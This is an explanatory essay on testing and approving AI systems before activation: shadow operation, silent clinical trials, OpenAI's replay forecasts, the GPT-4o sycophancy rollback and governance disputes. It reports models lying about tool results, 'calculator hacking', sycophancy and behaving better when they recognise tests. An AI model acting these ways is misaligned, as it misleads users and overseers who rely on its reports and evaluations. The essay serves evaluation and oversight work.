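Many hospitals do test their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which 71% of US hospitals were using predictive AI in their health records in 2024. Among those users, 76% of hospitals in a larger system and 41% of independent hospitals had checked most or all of their models for accuracy on local data. Local data included data from "your hospital or health system", so some of the 76% may have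 relied on a test at another hospital in their system. The survey also didn't record whether the test took place before anyone used the model.

One objection to local validation is that small hospitals have too few cases to do it. Mass General Brigham has two critical access hospitals, which are very small and remote. Together they had 11,215 visits in five and a half months, but only 19 cases of sepsis under the definition the government uses for quality reporting. If a model caught about 60% of 19 cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 82%. The hospitals would need years of data to get a useful estimate, and Epic might have replaced the model by then.

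Staff are scarce as well. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a literature review, describes rural centres as overburdened and understaffed, with too little good data to evaluate models robustly. The College of Radiology expects most practices, particularly small ones, to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. Requiring every site to run its own full study would keep useful tools out of the places with the worst shortages of doctors, or lead those places to report studies they had not done.

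Sites can instead pool their results. The College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares how imaging AI performs at each site with national benchmarks. The College asked the FDA to require that any exempted product be able to send data to such a registry, and that manufacturers supply these products only to sites that agree to take part. A registry can reveal faults too rare for one hospital to notice. However, much of its data comes from tools already in use, so patients at the first sites bear the risk of faults that other sites can then avoid.

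A hospital group can also test a model centrally for all its members, as Mass General Brigham did, but results from the large hospitals can hide poor performance at the small ones. The two critical access hospitals contributed under 6% of the visits in that study, so the model could have done badly there without much effect on the overall figure. Dutta and colleagues reported the two hospitals' results separately, as any central scheme ought to do, even though the ranges are wide.

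The objection is therefore right about accuracy statistics, which a small site should mostly take from a similar one. It's much weaker against the rest of local validation, which needs very few cases. Before Mass General Brigham could run the model, its team had to match each input to the equivalent field in its own records, and the team checked its sepsis definitions by reading 35 randomly chosen patient records. A hospital with 20 beds can read that many records too. It can also time its own blood counts, decide who answers the alerts at night, and send a test alert to check that the person sees it. If the blood counts are going to the wrong field, the hospital will be able to tell from the first few patients.

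## What can shadow operation show before anyone is affected?

Shadow operation shows what a system would do with current requests, including ones that no tester would have thought of. The system's choices are not carried out, so bad ones do not affect anyone.

### How shadow operation works

For each request, the bank's program takes these steps:

1. It copies the request as it arrives.
2. It sends the original to staff and the copy to the assistant.
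3. It stops the assistant's replies and commands from reaching anything except a log.
4. It records what the assistant chose, which version chose it, and what information that version had at the time.
5. Later, someone compares the choice with what staff did, or with what happened afterwards.

Cloud companies sell most of this ready-made. *Shadow tests*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a service that sends a copy of each request to a new model but returns only the current model's answers. The customer can log the new model's answers or discard them.

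*Shadow mode deployments*, a blog post by nlathia, describes a team that had built text classifiers to decide when a customer should get an automatic answer. The team had trained them on old conversations with unreliable labels and didn't trust them with live ones. In shadow mode, the system ran the classifiers and logged their decisions, but sent nothing to customers. It also gave staff a sample of the decisions to check by hand. Within days the team knew what share of the proposed answers were right, and what share of the suitable conversations the classifiers had found.

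Comparing the new system with the current one automatically takes less effort. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes Diffy, a tool from Twitter that sends the same requests to the old and new versions of a program and reports where their answers differ. Its premise is that two versions are equivalent if they give similar answers to enough varied requests. That makes sense for a rewritten program that should behave exactly as before.

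Treating the staff member's choice as correct makes less sense for the bank. If the assistant and a member of staff choose different cards, either may be wrong, and even when they agree, a thief may have fooled them both. The bank should therefore have an experienced colleague review the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which choices were the assistant's. This also gives the bank an error rate for its staff, which it may never have measured.

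### Why outputs are hard to block

A classifier has one output, so engineers can block it in one place. But the assistant looks up an account, cancels a card, orders another and writes to the customer. The bank has to block every write, message and payment, because any that got through would affect a real person and count as activation. Google's *Canarying Releases* similarly warns that sending artificial test traffic to a billing system might cause it to charge real customers.

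The safest way to block the shadow assistant's actions is to give its account no right to change anything in the card system. Then a programming mistake can't cancel a card. The shadow copy can still disturb the live system, though. Google gives the example of two systems that share a cache, a store of recent answers. The copied requests fill the cache and make measurements of speed misleading. Shadow testing has the "zero impact" on the live system that Microsoft lists among its advantages only if the two systems share nothing that the copy can change or overload.

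Blocking also interferes with the task. Suppose the assistant sends a command to cancel a card, and the program blocks the command but reports that it succeeded. The assistant then checks the account and finds the card still active. It may try again or give up, and the log will contain a mistake that the assistant would not have made in live use. A staff member is also handling the same request, and if she cancels the card first, the assistant finds it already cancelled and takes no action.

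One remedy is to take a private copy of the account when the request arrives, apply the assistant's changes to that copy, and use it to answer the assistant's later lookups. This works for the bank's own records but not for an outside identity service that sends a code to the customer's phone.

Conversations are harder still to test this way, because the customer never sees the assistant's replies. If the assistant asks which of two cards she has lost, she can't answer, because she is talking to staff. The bank can give the assistant the real conversation so far and record its next step, but the assistant's own conversation stops there. To continue it, the bank would need synthetic customers like those in Nubank's simulator.

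OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with coding agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. They had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model acted as a judge and tried to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of this help and in 49.5% when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

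That is good evidence that the simulations look real. But the simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. A response can also look plausible and still be wrong about whether a command would have deleted a customer's file.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the bank shadows 10,000 requests picked at random and the reviewers find no wrong cancellations. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

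(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 in 10,000.

At one million requests a month, this rate would mean 300 wrong cancellations. The true number could also be zero, since the clean run is consistent with both. When a large number of requests produces no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly three divided by that number. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in reverse to show that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

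| Requests shadowed, with no failure | Time needed at the bank's full volume | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 9 days | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 month | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |

Checking the requests takes longer than collecting them. If the assistant and staff disagree about 2% of a million requests, reviewers have 20,000 cases to check. If they notice only four out of five wrong cancellations, a clean run of 10,000 is consistent with up to 375 failures a month instead of 300. If they find one failure, that upper bound rises to about 470, even if they miss nothing.

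The calculation also assumes that the shadowed requests are a fair sample of future ones, but a sample taken over seven hours on a Tuesday would miss weekend travellers. The overall figure can be a poor guide to the failure rate in small groups. If one request in a thousand comes from a thief, 10,000 requests include about ten thieves. Even if the assistant turned all ten away, the upper bound on its failure rate with thieves would be 26%, which corresponds to about 260 stolen cards a month.

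Whether 300 is too many depends partly on how often staff make the same mistake. If the review shows that staff cancel the wrong card five times in 10,000, the assistant would probably be an improvement even if its error rate were at the upper bound. But the bank would still need to assess the risk of theft separately, since the assistant could make fewer mistakes overall and still be much easier for thieves to exploit.

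### What OpenAI found by replaying conversations

Williams and colleagues tested how well a model's behaviour on past conversations predicts its behaviour after release. They call the method deployment simulation. It is a form of replay, because the new model receives conversations that have already ended.

The team picked users' messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. It deleted everything after each message and had the new model write the next reply. Another OpenAI model, with fixed grading instructions, then flagged replies that showed known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flagged became the forecast for live use. After the release, the team ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

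The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour before looking at the results. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

The team compared replay with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", drawn from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that every rate would be the same as for the previous model.

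In the categories that both methods covered, there were only 13 cases where the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where that test had found no failures in any model and so forecast no change. Across all the tracked categories, replay predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the large changes.

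A developer deciding on a release can't use the 92% directly, because nobody knows which rates will change a lot until the model is out. A more useful figure would be how often a large *forecast* change comes true. In the paper's figures for disallowed content, replay forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 on 12 occasions, and the direction was right on 10. One of the misses was help with violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.2, where the rate was forecast to fall by more than half but rose by about a quarter.

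The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable, as six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 illustrate. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
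| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, replay did no better than assuming nothing would change. Its forecasts were closer to the real rates for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates barely changed between the two models, so assuming no change was often nearly right. Replay was closer for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Across three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how well replay predicts change, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and last year's figures would show the same pattern.

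The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The simulated rates should have matched the real ones, but they did not for the categories with the largest errors. The team suspects that its replay software ran the model differently from the live service, and has since changed it. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This favours shadow operation, in which a developer can run the candidate on the same software that serves its users.

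Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, when nobody was looking for it, and the team's automated search through replayed conversations would have found it before the release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the team ran the search after the release.

The study reports that the team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. The team then improved its software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later it found two errors in its analysis, and correcting them made replay look worse against both simpler methods. Replay still beat the challenging prompts on exact rates in six of nine categories, but Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmation. OpenAI's summary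 for a wider audience, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5 times. It compares replay with the no-change assumption only for behaviours that changed a lot.

Another advantage of real conversations over purpose-built tests is that models are less likely to recognize them as tests. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of the conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is therefore more likely to misbehave in replay than in a conventional test. The same should be true of shadow operation, unless the model can tell from the blocked tools that it is being tested.

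OpenAI now uses replay before releases. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. By July, OpenAI was using it to forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, which it judged low enough to go ahead (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The company could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the software too much. Developers could avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the old software until they have the real figures.

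OpenAI replays its own staff's coding work. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) reports that Astra had about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks. The company treats this mainly as evidence about use by its staff, since outside customers do different work.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals call shadow operation a silent trial because clinicians can't see the model's predictions. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. That is a small number given that most American hospitals already use predictive AI, but hospitals probably don't publish every silent trial.

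The published trials are hard to compare. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another 2026 review, reports that Tikhomirov and colleagues found widely varying terms and reporting in silent trials and no formal guidance on how to run one. A project called CANAIRI is now developing guidance, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

A single silent trial can still be very informative. *The silent trial*, published in 2022, describes a model that predicts which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a build-up of urine, have an obstruction. The model's AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. Clinicians couldn't see the predictions, so no infant's care depended on them.

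The team then looked for the causes and found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. The further sets matter because a model repaired and retested on the same patients may only fit those patients.

Replaying recent records might have revealed the differences in age, but it could easily have missed the difference in image format if the archive had converted every picture to the old format. Silent trials are good at exposing differences between stored and live data. *DEPLOYR*, a 2023 description of software for running models inside health records, gives another example, in which researchers select their cases using facts that nobody knows at the time of the prediction. The bank's researchers would make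 this mistake if they left out every request that the customer later abandoned, because the live assistant has to respond before anyone knows whether the customer will give up.

Shadow operation can also reveal faults unrelated to the model's accuracy. STEP is software that finds new tissue slides, submits each one to a model once and records every failure. Three institutions have used it to run a silent trial of EAGLE, a model that predicts from a slide whether a tumour has a particular mutation. Campanella and colleagues list several faults that can occur around such a model: the system may fail to identify a patient, the slide may be unavailable, or the result may arrive after the doctor needed it. Testing the model's accuracy on stored slides would not reveal that a result would have arrived too late.

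In some trials, predictions can be checked by waiting for the outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a model that predicted, on admission, how long each patient would stay. The hospital, GOSH, ran it silently on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the actual stays. Hiding the predictions from staff made the test fairer, because staff who saw a predicted discharge date might have worked towards it.

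Sometimes only a rule separates a model from the people it might influence. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital tried a chatbot for patients preparing for surgery. They made their decision as usual, then typed in their question and read the chatbot's answer. This showed how clinicians would phrase their questions, which a hidden system can't show. The answer came too late to affect the decision already made, but it could still affect later ones, since a doctor who learns in the morning that the chatbot's answer differs from her decision may treat a similar patient differently in the afternoon.

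### What stays invisible

While staff handle every request, nobody reacts to the assistant, so the bank can't learn whether customers would understand the assistant's messages or whether staff would start approving its suggestions without reading them. In medicine, *DEPLOYR* argues that the final test of a model is how its use affects patients or the running of the hospital, and that measuring its accuracy on new patients is no substitute. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 article, takes a similar view and limits silent trials to measuring how a model behaves under natural conditions, before a later trial tests whether it helps.

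Some outcomes are also missing or misleading. Suppose bank staff refuse a suspicious caller, but the assistant would have sent him a card. If he never calls back, the bank won't find out whether he was a thief or an honest customer who gave up. In a hospital, a silent model may predict that a patient will get worse. If the doctors notice the same signs and treat her in time, she recovers and the prediction looks like a false alarm.

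Activation can also change the requests customers make. Customers who can get a new card in ten seconds may report the old one lost before searching for it. Williams and colleagues warn that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model, and that their results don't show that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do. Card reissue is such a change, because no customer has ever asked this chatbot for a card and received one.

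Neither method can detect most rare harms. OpenAI reports that the limit in its experiments was about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. At the bank, a failure in one of every 200,000 requests would affect five customers a month, which may be tolerable if each failure cancels a card but would be harder to accept if each one emptied an account.

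Shadow operation also reveals little about how thieves would attack the assistant. The assistant never replies, so a thief can't discover which story works on it, and every attack in the log was designed to fool a human. Running the shadow for longer won't fix this, so the bank has to pay people to attack a staging copy of the assistant that does reply. OpenAI likewise says that replay complements this kind of adversarial testing rather than replaces it.

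### Whose data the test uses

Shadow operation doesn't affect customers' cards, but it does send their data somewhere new. A request for a card might contain an address, an account number and a description of a mugging. The log keeps a second copy of these details, and more people read it. If the bank runs the assistant on its own servers and deletes the log after a few months, this goes only a little beyond what it already does with customers' requests. If it sends each request to an outside supplier's model, customers have better grounds to object, and the bank should tell them before the test starts.

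OpenAI used conversations only from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and its software removed identifying details first. The study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside developers' programs, and conversations with attached files, which the software could not process. Its forecasts therefore apply best to the kinds of conversations it included.

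Removing personal details can distort the results too. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.5 card that this step may have made the model appear to invent facts when it hadn't. The problem would be worse for the bank, because an assistant that can't see a customer's name and address can't check her identity.

Explicit consent makes the data less typical. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found far larger errors in the categories closest to the work of agents, which early chatbot users seldom asked for. Still, WildChat lets outsiders test models without access to private conversations and gives them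 a useful rough estimate for ordinary chat.

Hospitals handle consent differently. Singapore General Hospital classed the PEACH trial as quality assessment and decided it didn't need ethics approval, although clinicians saw the chatbot's answers. Under the approach in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (2026), an ethics board would review a silent study, usually by a faster route, and require checks for bias between groups of patients. Ethics review seems reasonable when a study uses medical records in a new way, and the faster route keeps the burden small. Patients may also know little about the plans. The hydronephrosis team found that patients didn't fully understand how the model would contribute to their care, and used this finding when designing the final version.

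Hiding a model's output from staff during a test can itself do harm. The model might flag a dangerously ill child whom the doctors have missed, or the bank's log might show a thief emptying an account. Before the test starts, someone should decide who reads the log, how soon, and when that person may warn the staff. Each warning makes the comparison between model and staff slightly less reliable, because the staff's choice is no longer independent of the model. The bank can mark those cases and exclude them from the comparison.

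## Who should decide on activation, and on what evidence?

When the shadow run ends, the bank has a research approval, a validation report and a log of the assistant's choices, which nobody has carried out. Someone must decide whether the assistant may cancel real cards. The researchers know the assistant best, but they have worked on it for a year and want to see it used, and their own tests are part of the evidence. The bank therefore leaves the decision to its risk committee. This helps only if the committee is independent in practice. That independence depends on several things, and an organisation can have some of them without the others.

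### What makes a decider independent

Someone who did not build the assistant can judge a bad result without already having an excuse for it. She loses that advantage if she works for the head of research and needs his support for a promotion, so she also needs a separate reporting line. At the bank, the committee answers to the board, and none of its members is responsible for making the assistant a success.

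The committee also needs access to the raw evidence. Suppose the researchers notice 80% of serious faults. If a committee member reads only their summary, she can't find anything they missed, and 20% of the faults get through. If she reads the logs herself and also notices 80%, only 4% get past both of them (0.2 × 0.2), assuming they miss faults independently. The real figure is probably between 4% and 20%, because two people at the same bank share many assumptions.

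Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in 2022, said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch that year on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, could always give an innocuous-sounding explanation when directors raised a concern. Directors could have checked those explanations if they had been able to read the company's records themselves.

The people who decide on activation should gain nothing from a launch. A bonus for putting card reissue into use would be an obvious conflict, but a fixed launch date can have much the same effect. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, some of its safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet the date its leaders had set, according to three anonymous sources in a report carried by the Sun Journal. The company had invited staff to a celebration before testing began. Testers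 can still find faults in these conditions, but they know their colleagues hope the model will pass.

Finally, the committee needs the power to keep the assistant off, even if the head of the card department has already announced it. Its members must also be able to refuse without losing their positions. Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for external safety checks, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the question of who would choose the checkers. A company that can replace a strict assessor with a lenient one still has most of the power over the decision.

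### Separation of duties in finance and security

Accountants have long divided decisions in this way to prevent fraud and catch mistakes. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, the US Government Accountability Office tells agencies to have different people authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the money or goods. A clerk who can register suppliers and approve invoices can invent a supplier and pay himself, but he needs an accomplice if a colleague approves the invoices.

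Computer security uses the same principle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes separation of duties in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation identifies and documents the duties that different people must perform, then sets system access rights to match. Some systems also use dual authorisation, in which a sensitive command runs only after two people approve it.

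Access rights matter most for a feature flag, because anyone who can edit the flag can activate the feature. The bank could let the assistant's engineers install code but not turn on card reissue. An operations manager could turn it on after the committee's decision, but could not change the code. A third person would review the log of changes to the flag, so the manager could not hide an unauthorised change.

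The restriction should apply only to turning the feature on. If the assistant starts cancelling the wrong cards at night, whoever is on duty should be able to turn it off on their own.

Separation of duties works especially well when the second person has something definite to check. An accountant can compare an invoice with the order and the delivery note. The committee has no such document to consult when it decides whether 300 wrong cancellations a month are acceptable, so it needs more time and more evidence than somebody approving an invoice.

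When a small organisation doesn't have enough people to separate every duty, the Accountability Office tells managers to design other controls instead. A company with five employees might ask an outside adviser to make the activation decision, or have the founder review each day's changes to the flag the next morning. The morning review is weaker because any harm has already happened by then.

### What the committee needs to see

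The activation record has to describe what will happen to customers and who will respond if something goes wrong, because the research approval record describes only what the researchers tested.

| Entry | What the bank's committee has before it |
|---|---|
| Version | The fingerprint of the assistant on the live server, read by an engineer outside the project, beside the one in the research approval |
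| Validation and shadow results | Every failure in the staging tests, with its fix; 10,000 shadowed requests with no wrong cancellation, and the upper bound of 3 in 10,000; the results of paid attacks on the staging copy |
| Unresolved objections | The fraud team's view that the shadow sample contained too few thieves, in its own words, and the head of research's reply |
| Group exposed | 1% of eligible requests, about 10,000 a month, during office hours |
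| Stopping rules | Pause at the fifth wrong cancellation, or the first card sent to a thief |
| Way to switch off | A rehearsal last Tuesday, in which all new requests went back to staff within a minute |
| Person on duty | A name, a telephone number and a deputy; either person may switch the assistant off without asking |

The two fingerprints might differ because an engineer fixed a small fault after the shadow run. The bank may not have to repeat every test, but somebody has to decide which results still apply to the new version and tell the committee.

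The bank should write the stopping rules before the first live request, just as the researchers set their threshold before the first test. It should also calculate how likely the rules are to pause the assistant at different error rates. Suppose staff cancel the wrong card in five of every 10,000 requests, and the bank will pause the assistant if it makes five such mistakes in its first 10,000. If the assistant's true error rate is one in 10,000, the chance of a pause is less than 1%. If its error rate is twice that of staff, the chance is about 97%. If the two rates are the same, the chance is 56%, so the committee should treat a pause as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the assistant is worse. These figures assume that the bank finds out about every wrong cancellation, which it won't if some customers never complain.

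Objections need their own entry because summaries tend to omit them. If nine testers are satisfied and one thinks the assistant is too easily rushed, a report that "testers were broadly positive" is accurate but leaves out the most useful observation. Staff should be able to send objections to the committee without going through the manager who wants to launch.

Staff also need to feel safe raising objections. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees said in emails that they were worried about inadequate monitoring of the company's newest models during testing. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that in October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said their dismissals could discourage others from raising concerns or working with independent experts.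 This is the researchers' own view of a dispute with their former employer, but staff who believe it may keep quiet even if it is wrong, and the activation record would then list no objections.

Contracts can have the same effect. OpenAI used to have agreements under which departing staff would lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. In 2024 it announced that it would stop using and enforcing them, according to a letter to Altman about safety and whistleblowing from two members of the US Congress (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

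### Five possible decisions

A committee that can only say yes or no will probably say yes too often, because a flat refusal seems harsh when the evidence is mostly good. The bank's committee has five options:

- Activate: the assistant may reissue cards for every customer whom the research approval covers.
- Activate with limits: it may do so for a smaller group, or with a cap on the number of cards a day.
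- Hold: the flag stays off until somebody answers a particular question by a particular date.
- Return: the assistant goes back to an earlier step, such as local validation, because it needs changing or the evidence has a gap.
- Reject: the bank will not use the assistant for this purpose, and the team should stop preparing it.

The committee would probably activate card reissue with limits. A clean run of 10,000 requests is too little evidence to activate it for a million customers a month, but enough to try the assistant on 1% of requests if the attacks on the staging copy also failed. If the fraud team's objection looks serious, the committee could hold the feature for two weeks and pay for more attacks.

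If activation is put on hold without a specific question to answer and a date to revisit the decision, the hold can turn into a rejection that nobody has to defend. Silence shouldn't count as consent either, so the flag should stay off if the committee cancels its meeting.

### How OpenAI approved and withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the evidence the company had before the release.

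The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training, so the model learned to write replies that users would rate highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

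| Evidence | What it covered | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers, in conversations that OpenAI calls "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with the company's written principles | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off; some worried about its tone and style |

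The testers did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly used those results to track progress.

The company then had to decide whether some testers' misgivings were reason enough to withhold an update that had scored well. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment.

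The A/B test deserved little weight on this point. People often like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in a test of whether users like it. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to help judge it. If the model had learned in training to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have improved its ratings in the test.

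It is less clear what OpenAI should have done about the testers. The company had made five major updates of this kind in a year, and it did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about one that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about every update, blocking a launch whenever someone felt that way would have stopped all five. A reasonable compromise would have been to hold the launch, ask the testers what bothered them, and then try the model on a few dozen messages from users with bad plans or false beliefs. That would probably have taken days, although it is easier to think of the right test after seeing the failure.

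OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. After two days of monitoring, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday it reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback could not undo the effects of any advice that users had already followed, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

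OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when the evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite users to try a model early. It had expected this update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it said it would announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

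These changes address the main failure, which was that an important kind of evidence was not formal grounds for stopping the launch. They do less to make the decision independent. OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch" without saying which person or group decided, and it did not say who would give the new approval. Even an independent committee might well have launched the update, given good test scores and a vague complaint.

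### The dispute over the GPT-4 safety board

The GPT-4o update failed because people gave too much weight to the wrong evidence. An earlier dispute at OpenAI was about whether the company had followed its approval process at all, and whether its directors knew.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new uses of OpenAI's models. No outside body oversaw it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, leading laboratories could mostly decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* observed.

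The best-supported allegation is that in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, in a new version of its search engine, Bing, before the safety board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the claim public in June 2024. Microsoft denied it, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that it was his only specific complaint and that it rested on what "some employees believed". Microsoft then acknowledged that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval, according to Warren and Trahan, who relied on reporting by the *New York Times*.

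The test was an activation, since people using Bing could receive the model's answers. The board had the right to withhold approval, but Microsoft could evidently run the test without it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the test harmed anyone, but it shows that an approval rule is weak when the people who give approval cannot prevent activation.

A second allegation concerns what Altman told OpenAI's directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a board meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Hagey's insiders also said that Altman had not told the directors about the India test.

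This allegation rests on insiders' accounts, and Altman could have been mistaken about the three features. The directors should not have had to work out whether he was. If they had received the committee's decisions directly, they could have seen at once that two approvals were missing.

The third allegation is that Altman wrongly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said this in sworn testimony, which came out in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Harrison Dupré points out that Musk runs a competing AI company, although this bears more on his motives than on Murati's.

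Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already made what appears to be the same allegation, about a model called GPT-4 Turbo, in a 52-page memo to the independent directors in 2023. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he was not a second witness. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in October 2025, Sutskever said that the screenshots in that part of the memo had all come from Murati. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and he realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman wanted it to.

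Sutskever said he had learned no new facts that changed his view, but had learned how important first-hand knowledge was. He described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". Murati's testimony is therefore the main evidence here. She is a first-hand witness to what Altman told her, though the lawyers would be better witnesses to what they had advised.

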